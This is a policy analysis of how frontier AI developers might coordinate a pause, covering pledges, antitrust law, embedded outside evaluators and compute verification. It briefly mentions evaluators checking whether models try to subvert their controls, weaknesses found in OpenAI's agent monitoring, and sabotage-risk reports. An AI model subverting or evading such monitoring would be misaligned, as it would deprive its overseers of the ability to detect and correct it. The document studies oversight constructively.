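Two other simplifications matter for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the finding that unsafe work is best when the risk is below a third does not apply to a disaster that would harm everyone. Enforcers in the model also deal with one rival at a time, whereas Anthropic can't train the same AI model cautiously for OpenAI's benefit and recklessly to keep up with xAI. Han and colleagues expect the basic race to work similarly with more participants, but they leave pledges among many developers to future work.

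### Four versions of a coordinated pause

A pause can depend on dangerous test results rather than on a rival's promise. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

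Besides pausing training, developers under this scheme stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on the market, and hold back related research papers. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how similar a model has to be. Competitors would probably dispute this, as Google and its critics disputed whether Deep Think was a new model.

The scheme has four versions.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | How rivals learn of a failed test | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
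|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Published results | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The developer notifies them | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor notifies them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator notifies them | The regulator | The regulator |

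Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, in which developers can choose convenient tests and decide how long to pause. A pausing agreement adds penalties, but a developer that expects to win the market may accept them rather than pause. Participants could also disagree about when to resume, because developers whose models passed will want to restart before the one whose model failed.

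They find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would do a lot of good and developers might accept it. A single auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to every developer. If each developer hired a different auditor, it would be harder to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the pause would let it catch up.

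The pauses of summer 2026 were voluntary. When OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack, nothing obliged its competitors to stop similar work. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A coordinated pause would require something close to this, but competitors were free to ignore his advice.

### What developers promised in 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

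*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main competitors replied to Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, and Altman agreed ninety minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Only Altman added a promise, saying OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators, which he called a "great idea", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

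Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the four that day, but he signed the White House Accord on September 29, along with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google and Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but he was praising audits rather than a slower pace.

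| Who | What they said or signed | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,171 employees, July | The American government should support the development of tools for pacing AI | Agreement on a need |
| Amodei, September 12 | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Unilateral promise |
| Amodei, September 12 | Developers should agree on limits to the pace | Proposal |
| Altman, September 12 | OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators too | Matching promise |
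| Musk and Hassabis, September 12 | Amodei is right, or broadly right | Agreement |
| Six companies, September 29 | Each will adopt four layers of control | Parallel promises |

Altman matched Anthropic's promise but apparently did not make his own depend on whether Anthropic kept it. A conditional promise would lapse if Anthropic sent its evaluators away. The accord's signatories also committed themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so OpenAI would still be bound if Meta failed to hire an auditor. Unconditional promises let developers act without waiting for one another, but give them no way to reward or punish a rival's conduct. Such promises suit audits better than a slowdown, because a company can adopt audits alone without falling far behind its rivals.

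The accord is also unenforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and plans for a joint standards body do not seem to have advanced beyond that agreement by December.

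Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On November 30, Amodei, Altman and Brockman all published further proposals. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

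Anthropic's six-week delay was the clearest restraint on pace in this period, and it did not depend on what rivals did. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would extend it if security was not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, though smaller-scale research continued. Rivals learned that Anthropic would wait for its own safeguards, but they did not learn whether it would wait longer if they also waited.

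Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to consider making every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he means it, Anthropic would accept another 46 to 76 days as long as its competitors had to wait too. It could make this a conditional commitment by promising to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google sign the same promise.

### Why antitrust law complicates an agreement

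American antitrust law could make that promise illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output, and Felstead warns that a court might put a joint pause in that category. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little risk of violating Section 1.

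Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. An engineers' association once argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' loss.

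Of the four versions of a coordinated pause, a pausing agreement carries the most legal risk and voluntary pausing carries little. A mutual auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs only with the auditor, though one company's failed test still stops another's product. A pause required by law largely removes the problem, since complying with it is not a conspiracy. Felstead points out that the terms that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence that competitors made an agreement.

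Four users of AI products have already claimed in court that the September statements amounted to an agreement. On September 18, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's company and Google in federal court in San Francisco. According to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), they argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other executives accepted it with their posts the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The court had not resolved the case by mid-November.

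The plaintiffs' argument looks weak because nobody specified how much to slow down or when. But a conditional commitment clear enough for rivals to rely on would include those details, which would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. To be useful, an exemption would have to cover the resulting agreement as well as the discussion, and it would have to bind everyone who could sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they would judge pauses by the rule of reason, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing statutes, such as one that protects joint research, offer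 only partial protection.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption think the companies are asking for too much. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who leads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". An exemption that covered only a published agreement with a fixed end date would partly address his objection, since outsiders could see what the companies had agreed to. But no exemption can make a developer keep its word, because it removes a penalty for agreeing to slow down without adding one for breaking the agreement.

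Altman said that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety. He is right about measures that a company can take alone, and probably about a good deal of cooperation too. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared information about threats lawful. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, agree that companies can collaborate on safety without an exemption. But Vinson & Elkins thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. OpenAI therefore cannot use the lack of an exemption as an excuse to delay its own safety work, though developers that agreed to limit their pace together could still face antitrust problems.

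Developers could also slow down in turn without agreeing to anything. One postpones a training run, watches what the others do, and postpones the next one only if they have followed. This involves much less legal risk, but a developer has to guess what its rivals will regard as an adequate response, and the first to move may lose months before learning that no rival has followed.

### Developers outside the agreement

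An agreement among a few companies leaves every other developer free to catch up. A law could solve this within the United States. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's argument that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine repeats the charge of regulatory capture, and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, adds that the fixed costs of regulation would be unworkable for companies that build many small models. Exempting small models would answer much of this objection, but safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

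American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei concedes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, after which projects that have not slowed down would pull ahead. The American lead would last longer under a smaller slowdown. If Chinese developers keep up their present pace, a six-month lead lasts six months under a full American pause, a year at half speed and two years at three-quarters speed. A modest slowdown could therefore last for a useful amount of time even if China never joined. The lead would run out sooner if Chinese developers were speeding up, and later if they rely on copying American models, because slower American progress would then give them less to copy.

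Amodei's other reply is about a limit that China would also accept. He argues that slowing AI's self-improvement from extremely fast to merely fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make it much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The argument is plausible if both sides slow down, because their relative positions need not change much, but a side that slows down alone keeps losing ground to the other.

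The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nothing can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement, whereas satellites can count missiles. From outside, a data centre training a successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. The newspaper also cites a model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In that model, the follower stops sprinting if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. If that is right, showing Chinese developers what went wrong at Hugging Face could do more to bring about an agreement than the stricter export controls that Amodei also wants.

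Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese state press was just as hostile. The two countries did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's list of possible agreements runs from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through tests before release and a speed limit, to a full pause.

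The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere did not cover underground ones, because other countries could not detect them from a distance. An AI agreement that also covered only what rivals can observe might start with release dates. Developers would still be free to race internally, where they could use each new model to build the next.

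## Can outside evaluators make a developer's claims believable to rivals?

Outside evaluators can make a developer's claims believable to rivals if the evaluators see enough to catch a false claim and are free to publish what they find. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised arrangements for embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company). Both companies had announced these arrangements by November, but on very different terms.

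Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped a dangerous kind of training, and a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. An evaluator then investigates. It has a 60% chance of catching a false claim and never raises a false alarm. If it reports finding nothing wrong, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. That is just above two-thirds, the threshold above which caution is the better choice in the assurance game.

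If a rival initially thinks a developer's claim is 50% likely to be true, a clean report from an evaluator with less access might not change what the rival does. Such an evaluator might have only a 20% chance of catching a false claim, so its clean report would raise the rival's estimate to 56%, and the rival should keep racing. To change the rival's decision, an evaluator must be able to catch at least half of all false claims.

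### Why the freedom to publish bad news matters

Now suppose the developer can delete findings from the report, and the evaluator isn't allowed to mention the deletions. Every published report then looks clean, so the rival's estimate stays at 50% however good the evaluator is. The evaluation may still improve safety, because the developer can find and repair faults in its system. Blocking a whole report hides less than quietly deleting findings, since rivals who know that an evaluation took place will wonder why the report wasn't published.

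Letting the evaluator disclose redactions restores most of the lost information. Honest developers also have secrets to protect, so suppose that 30% of reports on true claims carry a notice that redactions affected the conclusions. Suppose also that a developer always redacts the evidence if the evaluator finds that its claim is false, and otherwise redacts as often as an honest developer. A report without a notice again raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the claim is true to 71%, while a report with a notice lowers it to 29%.

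Agreeing to such terms in advance is itself a signal, because a developer that knew its claim was false would face a 60% chance of public exposure, while an honest one would risk only the discovery of faults it didn't know about.

METR has already reviewed redactions in this way. Anthropic let it read the full version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

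### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's older contracts gave evaluators little of this freedom. They required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They also made results from unreleased models and the contract terms confidential, which made it hard for an evaluator to explain what it had left out.

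In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a pilot that came closer to embedding outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The pilot was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

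The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. Rivals therefore had independent evidence of the weaknesses but had to rely on OpenAI's word for the fixes.

Anthropic went considerably further in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had started to give a six-person METR team "employee-like access", with company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the publication terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

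OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The table compares these two arrangements with the earlier ones and with Anthropic's.

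| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication | Redactions | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Models before release | Around a launch | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | The contract terms were confidential |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | A broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
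| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools and staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Ongoing | No approval needed | Only narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |
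| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Its own report, without results from internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | It can say whether they affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's new terms are clearly better than its old ones, mostly because evaluators can now describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits Transluce to reporting what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This visibility gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

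The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is more damaging than the redactions, because rivals can buy access to a released model and test it themselves, but they can't examine an unreleased one. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management, but a rival would have to trust that committee to act on them.

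Apollo also works under an unusual rule that it can't publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule could protect OpenAI from gossip, though not completely from awkward facts. OpenAI would also find it harder to disown a formal confirmation than an engineer's remark.

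METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but a rival should treat Goodfire more as a consultant to OpenAI than as an independent check on its claims.

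Even Anthropic doesn't give all its evaluators as much freedom as it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. A favourable report from SecureBio is therefore weaker evidence than an identical one from METR, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

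The exclusion of architecture details may matter more to rivals than it seems. Some developers fear a race towards models whose reasoning people cannot read, and whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture. Without these details, METR could probably still test how well Claude's written reasoning reflects its behaviour, but it might not be able to prove to OpenAI that Anthropic wasn't developing a successor whose reasoning is unreadable.

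### Has OpenAI matched Anthropic?

Altman had promised employee-like access, so critics compared the November terms with how employees work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

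Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual evaluators and the employees they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article describes come from OpenAI and its evaluators. In a footnote the article cites, OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

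OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and fears that it is retreating from the stronger commitment to the weaker one.

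On the evidence so far, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The promise had no deadline, however, so OpenAI could still keep it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and its terms should show whether the first phase was a cautious start or a substitute for what Altman promised.

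Anthropic announced its arrangement 33 days after Amodei's pledge, while OpenAI took 65 days to announce a more limited one. Some of OpenAI's restrictions have innocent explanations. A company with valuable secrets would normally check visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lawyers may also have wanted to control what staff told outsiders, since California sued the company over its agents' conduct in the week of the announcement. OpenAI could therefore have imposed these restrictions even if it had no danger to hide, but they still leave rivals with less evidence.

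### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, who know where to look. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal's sources said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports identified neither the information nor the organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information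 with an outside firm. OpenAI later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

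The other two cases were different. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior colleagues supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model architectures to the press.

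OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute, and privacy concerns or legal advice may keep it from doing so. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought was their job, particularly since they say the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. Neither OpenAI's denial nor the researchers' suspicions establish the company's motive.

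The dismissals could weaken evaluations whatever their motive. If employees fear they will lose their jobs for speaking candidly, an evaluator's chance of detecting a false claim might fall from 60% to 40%. A clean report would then raise a rival's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 62.5% instead of 71%, which is too little to justify caution in the assurance game. Rivals who know about the dismissals should therefore give a clean report somewhat less weight, even though the evaluator's contract has not changed.

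Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their departure as a pretext to end its work with METR, but it did not do so. They also asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A list of approved employees makes the rules clearer, but the researchers presumably hoped for less restrictive ones.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In all these arrangements, the developer chose its evaluator and could decide not to invite it back. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI said in its 2025 account that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

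METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has the money to keep operating even if it offends a developer. But a nonprofit that takes no fees still needs developers to give it access, and it may soften its criticism to keep that access. The temptation should be weaker for an evaluator that works with several developers, because losing access to any one of them would matter less.

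Results are also easier to compare when one evaluator serves several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model launches. With fewer restrictions on publication, this arrangement would be close to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed for coordinated pauses.

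An evaluator that works with several competing developers holds secrets from each of them. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. METR, an outside evaluator, has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

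Secrets can also leak when people change jobs. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, which has now hired Apollo to assess it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which could limit such problems. But very long periods would make it hard for evaluators to recruit, because few people understand frontier models well enough to do the work.

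### Why evaluators can't prove that nothing is hidden

An evaluator can confirm that a training run exists much more easily than it can prove that there are no others. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 training jobs in a quarter and one broke a promise. An evaluator that examines 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding that job. If ten jobs broke the promise, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 65%. But a developer that wanted to hide a job would leave it off the list it gave the evaluator, and sampling from that list could not find it.

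Employee-like access makes evaluators more likely to detect a hidden run, because it leaves traces such as bills, messages and unusually busy engineers. But a large company generates far more material than a small team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, a comparison Anthropic itself had made.

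AI can help with the reading, but it makes mistakes. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If agents report that something went wrong, a person can check the evidence, but a finding that nothing went wrong is unreliable because nobody knows what the agents missed.

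Evaluations also become outdated. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21 and published their summary 93 days later, on October 22. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, and it launched GPT-6 Astra between those dates. Some delay is sensible, since publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

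A rival deciding whether to continue a joint pause needs to know what is happening this month. An evaluator could send the rival a short weekly confirmation, such as "the run is still stopped", and keep the details for a later report. A missing confirmation would alert the rival without revealing how anyone might attack the developer. None of the announced arrangements appears to include confirmations like these.

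### Compute accounting and hardware checks

Compute accounting could limit what a developer can hide. An inspector counts the developer's chips, works out how much computation they could have done, and subtracts the work the developer can document. The remainder is the most computation that an undeclared run on those chips could have used.

For example, suppose a developer has 500,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed on average. If the inspector can't account for 2% of the chips over 90 days, the missing computation comes to:

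10,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is three times the threshold for covered models in Anthropic's legislative proposal, so the accounts could miss a substantial model. But if the developer's next frontier model would need 100,000 of those chips for the same 90 days, the accounts would rule out a hidden training run for it, which is the assurance rivals mostly need.

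The accounts would fail if the developer had chips that the inspector didn't know about, perhaps rented through another company. Records from chip sellers and cloud providers would help the inspector find them, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Better training methods are a more lasting problem, because a training run small enough to hide might produce a far more capable model next year than it would this year.

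A developer could also claim that its chips were answering customers when they were doing reinforcement learning, since both involve models generating large amounts of text. Hardware-based verification is meant to detect this. A chip, or a device attached to it, would keep a record of its calculations that the owner could not alter, and an inspector would rerun a random sample of those calculations to check whether they matched the declared work. If the developer had falsely described 5% of the work, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one instance. The inspector would be sampling from everything the counted chips had done, unlike the evaluator with an incomplete list.

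Checks of this kind could also protect trade secrets. If a trusted machine repeated the calculations and reported only whether the results matched, no evaluator would have to see the model. But the hardware could show only what was computed, not whether the developer's safeguards were adequate or what its executives intended, so people would still have to examine the safety claims.

Compute accounting is much closer to being usable. Developers already keep records of how they use their chips so that they can schedule jobs and pay bills, but the records lack a common format and outside evaluators need permission to see them. Anthropic considers information about its computing power too sensitive to publish. However, Infobae's list of exclusions for METR does not include this information, so METR might be able to check the accounts and publish only its conclusion.

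Hardware-based verification is less mature. Some chips on sale can prove to a remote computer that they are genuine and running approved low-level software, but this doesn't show whether they are training a model. Systems that could link a chip's records to a particular training run still appear to be research projects. They would have to resist tampering by a wealthy owner with physical possession of the chips, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. Competitors that wanted to verify a 90-day pause in 2027 would therefore do better to have embedded evaluators check the accounts every week or two than to wait for new hardware.
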